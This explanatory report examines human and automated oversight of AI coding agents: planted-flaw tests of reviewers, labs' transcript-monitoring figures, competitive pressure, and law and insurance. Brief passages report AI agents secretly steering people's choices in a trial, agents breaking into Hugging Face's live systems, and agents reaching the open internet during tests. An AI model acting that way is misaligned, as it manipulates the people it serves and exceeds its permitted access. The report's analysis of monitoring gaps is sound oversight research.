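Rotating reviewers can help only a little with approval prompts. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, and perfectly timed breaks would probably not raise the rate above that. Rotation may help more in code review, where reviewers start out more attentive, but a newcomer has to learn how the code works. A firm could rotate reviewers within the team that owns the code, or follow the example of the smear laboratories and limit how many lines one person may review in a day. Neither arrangement has been properly tested on agents' code.

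### Seeded-flaw tests

A firm can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting flaws and counting how many they catch. Airports do this continuously, using software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag. The software then tells the screener that the threat was artificial and records whether they spotted it.

The planted threats also make screeners expect to find something. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched baggage-like pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If one code change in 200 has a serious flaw, planting flaws in another 2% of changes would make flaws five times as common, which might keep reviewers more alert.

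A good score on planted images does not guarantee good security. In 2015, ABC News reported that US government investigators had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered searches of people as well as bags, and the investigators could adapt their methods, whereas stored images test only whether a screener recognises the kinds of threat someone thought to include.

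Clinical laboratories are a precedent for testing a whole organisation. For most regulated tests, American laboratories receive five samples three times a year whose contents the tester already knows, and must usually get at least 80% right. They have to handle these samples like patients' samples, but they know which ones are tests. When Hansen, Caudill and Boone disguised test samples as ordinary ones in a 1985 study of 13 drug-testing laboratories, the laboratories did much worse than on samples they knew to be tests. Code reviewers should therefore know that the firm plants flaws in the code, but not where they are.

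The consent of those responsible matters too. In 2021, Linux maintainers barred contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed changes without permission. A firm that plants flaws to test its reviewers would need to tell its staff about the practice, keep a private register of the flaws, and have software block each one from being merged, even if a reviewer approves it.

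Suppose the online shop plants 40 flaws in a month's changes, 20 that would cause a crash and 20 that would create a security weakness. Reviewers catch 26 of them, or 65%, and also find 39 real flaws. If they catch real flaws at the same rates as planted ones, the shop can estimate how many real ones they missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this method for software testing in the early 1970s.

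| | Crash flaws | Security flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Planted flaws caught | 18 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 26 (65%) |
| Real flaws caught | 27 | 12 | 39 |
| Estimated real flaws present | 27 ÷ 0.9 = 30 | 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 | 60 |
| Estimated real flaws missed | 3 | 18 | 21 |

The shop catches 65% of flaws overall, but its main problem is security weaknesses, which make up 18 of the 21 flaws it misses. It can try an automated reviewer on the same 20 planted security flaws. If the automated reviewer catches 14, including eight that people missed, the two together catch 16, or 80%. On that estimate, missed security flaws would fall from 18 a month to six. The shop should also count how many sound changes each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every flaw.

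These estimates are rough. With 40 planted flaws, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%, which puts the number of missed flaws between about 11 and 40. If the planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones, the shop will also underestimate how many it misses. A fall from 65% to 50% the next month could easily be chance, and the shop would need about 170 planted flaws in each period to detect a fall of that size reliably. A large company could plant that many in a month, but a team of three would probably have to pool its results with other firms.

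## What frontier labs disclose about their own review of agents

Frontier labs, the largest users of agents, disclose how much work their agents do and how much of it people look at, but not how many planted flaws their human reviewers catch. The disclosed figures are still relevant to competitive pressure, because these labs have few close rivals and at least one expects an early lead to become lasting.

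Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) gathered the figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They define "handoff" as the gradual transfer of AI research from a lab's staff to its agents, and name competition as one cause. Apollo has a commercial interest in the subject, since it announced in January that it was setting up a team to build products for monitoring agents (Apollo Research, 2026). But most of the figures come from the labs, which decide what to report and in what units.

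### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Agents have taken over most of the first. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and by November the share was above 90%. Anthropic also grades research tasks on a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. An agent that leads a task completes most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic reported no category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

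These figures measure who does the work, and a person may still check all of it. Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless infer from the 26% that labs are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. The definition of "led" doesn't support this, and they later write in the same report that people still make those decisions. METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic from the inside, also describes a smaller role for AI. According to Globaia's summary of its findings, AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

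Labs have handed review to agents at nearly the same pace. Other AI systems screen most of what the agents do, and people look at a small selection of what those systems flag.

Decisions have shifted to agents the least. Senior staff and safety committees still decide whether to release a model, for example. Pistillo and colleagues see an early sign of change in an Anthropic project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Agents then closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Choosing experiments is also a much smaller responsibility than approving a release.

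People with the formal power to decide can also use it badly. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. The agents' influence depends on how often people would have made the same choice unaided. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it warned that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". In a November securities filing, it said it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but it did not specify which.

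### Fifty transcripts a week

According to Apollo's report, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. A transcript is the record of what an agent wrote and did in a session. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it reports that the monitors flag one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of roughly 50 to 100 million a week.

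| | At 2 flags per 1,000 | At 1 flag per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts a week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All transcripts a week | 50 million | 100 million |
| Transcripts that people read | 50 | 50 |
| Share of flagged transcripts read | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of all transcripts read | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |

OpenAI's disclosures imply a higher rate. Its monitors escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions for human review. The comparison is rough because the two labs may divide work into sessions differently, and reviewers may not read every escalated session in full.

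The 50 transcripts include only those read for safety review, in which people look for signs that an agent is deceiving its users or pursuing something they did not ask for. The count leaves out engineers who read an agent's fix before merging it, and it covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* separately lists several other checks, including monitoring of pull requests and informal monitoring through staff's daily use of the model. People at Anthropic therefore check far more than 50 pieces of agents' work a week, but outsiders cannot tell how many more.

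An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it merges. When Anthropic ran this reviewer over past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which had got past the checks in place at the time. The published result does not cover false alarms.

The number of transcripts is enough to explain why people don't read them all, even without competition. If a transcript takes 15 minutes to read, reading fifty million a week would take 12.5 million hours, which is full-time work for more than 300,000 people. Reading only the flagged ones would take 625 people. But reading 500 a week instead of 50 would take 125 hours, or about three people. Even at two hours per transcript, it would take 25 people, and Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees. Anthropic could therefore read several times as many transcripts as it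 does. It may believe that the rest are not worth reading, or it may prefer to use those people elsewhere, and that preference could reflect pressure from rivals.

Whether 50 transcripts are enough depends mostly on how well software picks them. Suppose 100 transcripts a week contain serious misbehaviour and the monitors flag 80 of those. If the later filtering puts 40 of the 80 among the 50 that people read, reviewers see 40% of the cases each week. If the filtering is no better than chance, they see about one case every 25 weeks. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review that follow the flags. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Neither lab has thus published how much serious misbehaviour its human review catches, which is the figure needed to judge whether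 it reviews enough transcripts.

Reviewing very little of what agents produce can be harmless when something else verifies the result. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need at least 3,500 years to get through the output. Software checked the proof, so nobody had to read it all. That check shows the mathematics is right, but it doesn't cover what else the agents did while working on it.

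The labs have also released some information about how quickly they review agents' work. Anthropic's reviewers almost always read a selected transcript within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is new. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but another 2.5 hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Faster reading would have made little difference, because most of the delay came between seeing the flag and acting on it.

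Anthropic's monitors now raise 100,000 flags in an ordinary week, and software filters them so that people don't have to read every one. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an emergency would overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could process 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. This calculation assumes that a person reads every flag. At Anthropic, 5,000 more flags would be a 5% increase, and the software would filter them like the others. The danger there is that the filter would leave out the transcripts that mattered.

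### Why agents spend most of their time waiting

Pistillo and colleagues argue that labs will hand over more review because people are now the slowest part of the process. They cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, reports this figure for interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs. The figure includes all waiting, whether for permission, for somebody to read the agent's work, for its next task, or for a user who is away.

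Much of the waiting probably has nothing to do with oversight. Suppose an engineer runs five agents, each of which works for ten minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention. If the engineer deals with them in turn, each agent's cycle lasts 50 minutes, of which it works for ten, has the engineer's attention for ten and is queued for 30. Every agent waits 80% of the time, although the engineer never stops working. Even if all of the engineer's attention goes to review, review accounts for only a quarter of the waiting. With ten agents, the waiting rises to 90%, although the engineer reviews each piece of work as carefully as before.

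The distinction affects how much a lab could gain by dropping review. If all of the waiting disappeared, sessions would finish five times as fast. If review is a quarter of the waiting, dropping only review would make them 1.25 times as fast. Review's actual share of the waiting is unpublished, so the 80% gives only an upper limit on the gain.

Removing people from the process doesn't keep an agent busy either. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed agents as they built 11 features for a phone app overnight with no person involved. One agent approved the plans, others wrote the code, and two AI reviewers checked each feature. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest included time spent running tests and building the app. This was one developer's small project, and a lab's research experiments may involve even longer waits.

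Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle engineer. The study's estimate of reading time is better evidence of a shortage of attention. At 250 words a minute, an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week. Marketing staff would need 12 hours. Much of this text is probably not worth reading, but somebody has to decide which parts are, and the agents give little help. One engineer compared them to children who show the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger.

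Employees have responded by supervising differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of their interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Some of this is a new kind of oversight, such as building tools that show what many agents are doing, and some is ordinary management, such as writing the agents' instructions.

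Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better agents need fewer corrections, so the fall alone doesn't show that staff became careless. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) ("Employment changes inside Anthropic"), a Korean summary of the workforce study, adds that staff later deleted or reverted agents' code at about the same rate as human code. This is only mildly reassuring, as it was at the company that told its engineers to double their output.

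### What labs and their staff say about rivals

Anthropic acknowledges the pressure in *When AI builds itself*, where it expects companies to make hard choices about safety "under competitive and geopolitical pressures" unless there is worldwide coordination. It says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argues that a pause by one lab would achieve much less because it would mainly change who is in front. The firms modelled in *Racing to Ruin* are in the same position. Anthropic's conditional promise is also easy to make while nobody can verify a pause.

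Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean article on Anthropic's disclosures, summarises his argument that the industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities. His reasons are that AI has begun to help build its successors across the industry, and that OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The article also describes a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier labs had by then asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research.

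Both texts show a willingness to accept a rule that binds everyone, which the first section treats as one sign that competition is at work. However, a general slowdown would also help whichever lab was ahead when it began, so a leading company could favour one for selfish reasons. That objection is weaker for the employees, many of whom would be asking for limits on their own work. Their statement is about the speed of research, though, and doesn't say that anyone had dropped a particular check.

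Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic saying that the industry had put competition ahead of safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An employee quoted in the workforce study described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Coxon's complaint doesn't include a specific decision, and the employee's doesn't explain where the pressure inside the company came from.

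Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much research AI performs, how well Anthropic oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic says it would expect these numbers to shift if labs coordinated on a slower pace, so it seems to accept that the lack of coordination affects at least some of them. It does not say how many transcripts people would read each week under such an agreement.

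### Clauses about competitors in safety policies

Labs also have formal policies that set safeguards according to how dangerous a model's abilities are, and the two best-known policies have included provisions for responding to what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

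Anthropic has given itself more room over time to relax its safeguards in response to competitors. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it said it might loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. Under the October 2024 version, it might reduce its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

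The February rewrite is the clearest case of a lab naming its rivals as a reason for a decision it had already taken, although a lab may prefer to blame competitors for a change it wanted for other reasons, such as revenue. The clauses are weaker evidence because they show only that a company foresaw the pressure, and a company may never use an exception it writes. All of them deal mainly with safeguards for dangerous models, and none sets rules for how many transcripts people read or whether an engineer reviews an agent's code.

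Pistillo and colleagues similarly move from an expectation to a causal claim. Their evidence that competition drives the handoff is a theoretical argument based on Amdahl's law and a passage from Anthropic about how an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". A lab that believes this has a strong motive to remove anything slow, but the passage does not identify a check that Anthropic removed. *When AI builds itself* attributes the strain on human reviewers more simply to engineers now merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

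### Decisions that went against speed

Labs have also made choices that reduced their sales or slowed them down. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a newsletter, describes how Anthropic has strictly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview since April 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, it restricted prompts about security, biology and chemistry. A company that cared only about winning customers would not have imposed these limits. Fable 5 also refuses requests related to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, and gives worse answers about how to build advanced AI. However, these two restrictions also protect Anthropic's competitive position.

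A lab can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intends to use only internally. This restriction makes outsiders safer, but the model's agents can still write code and run experiments at Anthropic, where the quality of internal review matters most. The model may also speed up Anthropic's research while rivals cannot study it. A restricted release is therefore good evidence of caution towards the public, but it doesn't show much about how carefully a lab reviews its own agents.

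Moving staff is a more direct cost. Kelly writes on the blog of software vendor Waxell that Anthropic temporarily shifted about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in early April. That is about 4% of a workforce of 3,500, and most of those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell. Better security also helps win business customers, so competition may have encouraged the move as well as making it expensive.

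Automated monitoring is the labs' best answer to the figure of 50 transcripts. Anthropic reports that AI systems screen nearly all of its agents' activity on its most-used platform, and OpenAI reports the same for most of the settings where it deploys models. Few companies ever recorded and screened everything their human engineers did, so oversight at these labs has probably increased if measured by the share of activity examined. The monitors also make later searches possible. After agents reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find the cases, more than any human team could have read. But monitors, like automated code reviewers, can make the same errors as the agents they check.

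A researcher would need dated records to find out whether rivals affect review. Anthropic's figure of 50 transcripts a week covers only one point in time, so outsiders can't tell whether the number fell when OpenAI released a stronger model or rose when the pressure eased. Weekly hours of human review would be a better measure than the share of transcripts that people read, because that share falls whenever agents do more, even if the reviewers' work stays the same. The researcher could then compare those hours with the release dates of competing models and the number of flags the monitors raised.

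## Laws, liability and insurance for firms that use agents

Frontier labs choose what to disclose about their checks, and most firms that only use agents disclose nothing. The law still applies to those firms, with some rules requiring a particular check and others making a firm pay for harm but letting it choose its own checks. Both kinds of rule can work where good intentions would not, because they also bind a firm's rivals. In the two-firm game, a large enough liability charge made both firms keep their checks.

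### Checks for brokers, listed companies and card handlers

Before 2010, some US brokers let fast traders send orders to the exchanges under the broker's name without passing through its risk checks. The checks took time, so traders who wanted speed could choose a broker that skipped them. The research firm Aite estimated in 2009 that such orders made up 38% of US share trading. The SEC ended the practice with its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. The rule requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers could no longer attract customers by skipping the checks, so they had a reason to make them faster instead.

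The rule also requires a broker to describe its controls in writing, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. Knight Capital did most of this before its 2012 trading failure, according to the SEC's settlement order, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's staff judged the firm compliant largely by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some reviews were meant to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. Eight senior employees signed statements of compliance, and the chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure.

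The SEC found Knight's certificate defective because it stated that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. An automatic limit might have curbed the faulty server's trading, which better wording in the certificate would not have done. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it, and the firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

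The SEC (2013) announced that Knight's case was its first enforcement action under the rule. Goldman Sachs paid $7 million in 2015 and Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 over later failures. These cases show that brokers subject to the rule can still lack working controls, but they don't show how many errors the controls have stopped. The fines probably add little deterrence, since Knight's $12 million fine was less than 3% of what it had already lost.

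Companies listed in the United States have a broader duty under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Their managers must assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give its own opinion. Because software calculates much of what companies report, auditors examine who can change it, and they usually expect someone other than the developer to approve a change before release. The Act does not mention code review, and its control requirements cover only systems that affect the accounts. At the online shop, they would cover a change in how the software records revenue but not a new button.

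The Act did change behaviour. The economist Peter Iliev compared small companies on either side of the size threshold for these assessments. He found that companies subject to the duty reported their earnings more cautiously, but their costs rose and their market value fell. His results concern accounting, so they are only indirect evidence about software changes.

If 5% of all changes lack approval, an auditor who samples 25 changes has a 72% chance of finding at least one of them. But if an engineer approved every change within two seconds of opening it, the auditor would find a valid approval for every change sampled, however large the sample.

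The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, comes closer to requiring code review. It binds businesses that handle card data through their contracts with banks and card networks. Version 4.0.1 requires a business to review its own software for vulnerabilities before release, but an automated tool can do the review. If the business chooses manual review, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author. An authorised person must also approve changes to live systems. The online shop could therefore replace its human security reviewer with a scanner and still comply. The scanner might do better, but the standard doesn't set a minimum share of flaws that either must catch.

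Firms can also pass an assessment and then let their controls lapse. Verizon, which assesses compliance with the standard, found that only 27.9% of organisations were fully compliant at interim checks in 2019. Nor does certification guarantee security. The retailer Target was certified in September 2013, weeks before hackers began stealing 40 million card numbers. The hackers got in with a contractor's login, however, so the theft is weak evidence about code review.

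### European oversight and security duties

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Stand-alone systems in this class include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that ranks job applicants is covered, but an agent that repairs an online shop normally isn't. If a coding agent helps build the ranking software, the oversight duty applies to the finished system, not to the coding agent.

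Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A firm could meet this requirement on paper by appointing and training a supervisor, but still give that person too many decisions to review properly, such as 500 a day.

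Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, citing late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their designs change significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to release products shortly before the deadline, with less oversight built in than the rules would later require.

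There is thus no evidence yet on whether the two articles change behaviour, and experience with similar rules is discouraging. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on both articles and could use them to ask firms for evidence that their supervisors catch errors.

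The Cyber Resilience Act affects more firms that use coding agents, because it covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It generally does not cover ordinary websites such as the online shop's. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities via the Single Reporting* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists deadlines of 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

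The Act's remaining duties start on 11 December 2027, as Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) explains. Products must then have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and makers must test and review their security regularly. Firms in Checkmarx's survey admitted to knowingly releasing vulnerable code, and these rules would outlaw some of those releases. However, a ban on known vulnerabilities gives firms a reason not to look for them, so its effect depends largely on how strictly regulators enforce the duty to test. Most makers will be allowed to assess their own products.

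Reporting duties are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because victims or researchers may reveal an attack that the maker did not report. They also seem to have a modest effect. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found in 2011 that US state laws requiring firms to disclose data breaches reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%.

| EU duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 |
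| New product liability rules | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act oversight, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act oversight, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### Requiring a signature or requiring detection

Suppose the law required an engineer to approve each of the online shop's 1,000 monthly changes. Proper reviews would take the 2,000 hours calculated earlier, but two-minute reviews would take only 33. An inspector who counted signatures would find 1,000 either way. The law would stop rivals from competing by dropping review, but they could still compete by reviewing faster. Output targets and fatigue would also shorten reviews. The firm would then comply fully while its engineers approved nearly everything without comment.

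A law that required human approval of each command could require the less effective check. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, yet a firm could comply with such a law by relying on people alone but not on the classifier alone.

Some rules require people to take part in or oversee decisions made with AI. The Bank of Thailand, for example, requires this when banks use AI for decisions such as approving credit, according to Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*. Kang proposes extending this principle to the agents that write a bank's software. For code that affects credit approval, a person would approve both the plan and the release. For a change to the customer app, a person would approve only the release, and internal tools would need no routine approval. The agent that wrote the code could never approve its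 release, and uncertain cases would get the strictest level of review.

Kang estimates from a model, not from measurements, that this would preserve 84–97% of the agents' speed. The strictest tier would record the reviewer's identity, the times, the reasons and any modifications. Somebody who hasn't read the code, or an agent working for them, can produce most of these records. Kang also suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, which would reveal the laziest approvals.

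Kang's condition on rejection rates could make the problem worse. A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 faultless releases in a row if reviewers reject fewer than 5% of its changes and the compliance department agrees. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a rejection rate of zero, which helps the task qualify for lighter review. Twenty faultless releases are also weak evidence, since a type of task that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of producing them.

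A detection rule would instead require a firm to show what share of planted flaws its checks catch. The firm could use people, machines or both, but an engineer who approved everything unread would fail. A test with too few flaws can pass firms that fall short. Suppose the law requires a catch rate of 80%. A firm that really catches only 60% would pass a ten-flaw test about one time in six, and might retake it until it passed. It would pass a 50-flaw test about twice in a thousand attempts.

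Firms could cheat here too, by planting easy flaws or warning reviewers about the test. An outside body would have to choose the flaws, keep them secret, replace them regularly and measure false alarms. Financial regulation offers a precedent. Since January 2025, the EU's most important financial firms have had to let testers simulate a realistic attack on their live systems at least every three years. Unlike a signed policy, such a test shows whether the firm notices an attack.

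A signature is still useful because it identifies who must answer for a decision. This matters most for rare decisions that no test can easily imitate, such as releasing a new credit policy. For thousands of routine code changes, a detection rule would give better evidence than a signature that the check works.

### Product liability in Europe

Liability rules do not prescribe any check. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. Software now counts as a product. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, so records of approvals are no defence.

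The directive also helps victims prove their case. If a manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. It does the same if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Such rules could include parts of the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It remains liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract.

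But the directive covers few of the losses that agents have caused so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. PocketOS lost business data, so it would have no claim. Customers whom the online shop charged twice lost only money, which is not covered either. If the shop leaked their card numbers, they would have to rely on data protection law, because the data would have been copied rather than destroyed. The directive would cover the harm if an agent's faulty update deleted a family's photographs or made a medical device give the wrong dose.

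Some of the uncovered losses may fall on the people who use agents. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their bank login will bear any resulting losses. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault under national law, including for businesses, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argues for a new attempt in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Parliament's centrist groups disagree on whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

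The product liability rules will also start at different times in different countries. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025, since updated) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that by August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and eight other countries had published bills. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability") that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country passes its law, victims there generally cannot use the directive against a private company.

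National versions also differ on whether a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Most of those that Freeman and colleagues describe allow this defence, but Finland's draft does not. The defence should rarely help a firm that skipped review, since an ordinary reviewer could have found most coding faults.

### Negligence and consumer protection in the United States

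American negligence law requires firms to take reasonable care. In a well-known formula from 1947, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under this formula, skipping a $10,000 review is negligent if the review would remove a 1% chance of a $2 million loss, because it would prevent an expected $20,000 of harm. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the system caused the harm autonomously.

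A firm also cannot excuse skipping a check by pointing out that its competitors skip it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held the owners of these two liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If courts applied this reasoning to software, an industry-wide race to drop review would not protect any firm from liability.

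Delta Air Lines is suing CrowdStrike over a faulty 2024 update that Delta says cost it about $500 million. Delta argues that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed its claim of gross negligence to proceed. CrowdStrike argues that its contract limits what it owes to a few million dollars. Such limits are common between businesses, and many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A firm that skips a check therefore avoids much of the expected cost of doing so.

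Consumer protection law covers financial losses better. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that this power can extend to poor data security. The Commission can also act against deception. If the online shop promised that an engineer reviews every change, but an agent approved changes through the engineer's account, the promise could be deceptive.

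The law is weaker at specifying what a firm should do. In 2018 another appeals court threw out a Commission order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without defining the term. A required detection rate would be less open to that objection.

Liability for negligence can also discourage firms from testing how well their checks work. If a firm learns that its reviewers catch only 40% of planted security flaws and does nothing, a future plaintiff can use that result as evidence, while a firm that never ran the test can plead ignorance. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by keeping test results out of court for firms that acted on them, or by making the tests compulsory.

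### Insurance

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear rare, extreme losses, so that reckless firms do not outcompete careful ones. Few firms could pay for such losses themselves, so the rules' effect on oversight of agents would also depend on insurers.

Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a check costs the online shop $15,000 a year and reduces the chance of a $1 million loss from 4% to 2%. The check saves $20,000 in expected losses, so an uninsured shop that could pay for such a loss would keep the check. If the shop buys full insurance at a price that doesn't depend on the check, it can save $15,000 by dropping the check. But if the insurer can verify the check and charges $20,000 less because of it, the shop would keep it.

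Evidence from driving suggests that liability and insurance both affect safety. In 2004, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose in US states that limited drivers' liability and wider insurance coverage also increased deaths. Companies may respond differently from drivers, but the incentives are similar.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion of claims from almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional errors. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them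 at the time.

An insurance exclusion returns the loss to the firm, which should make a solvent firm more careful. But a shop with only $300,000 to lose gains $6,000 from the check in the example, so it would drop the check and leave its victims with most of the loss. Exclusions improve safety least at small firms with little money, unless customers refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier.

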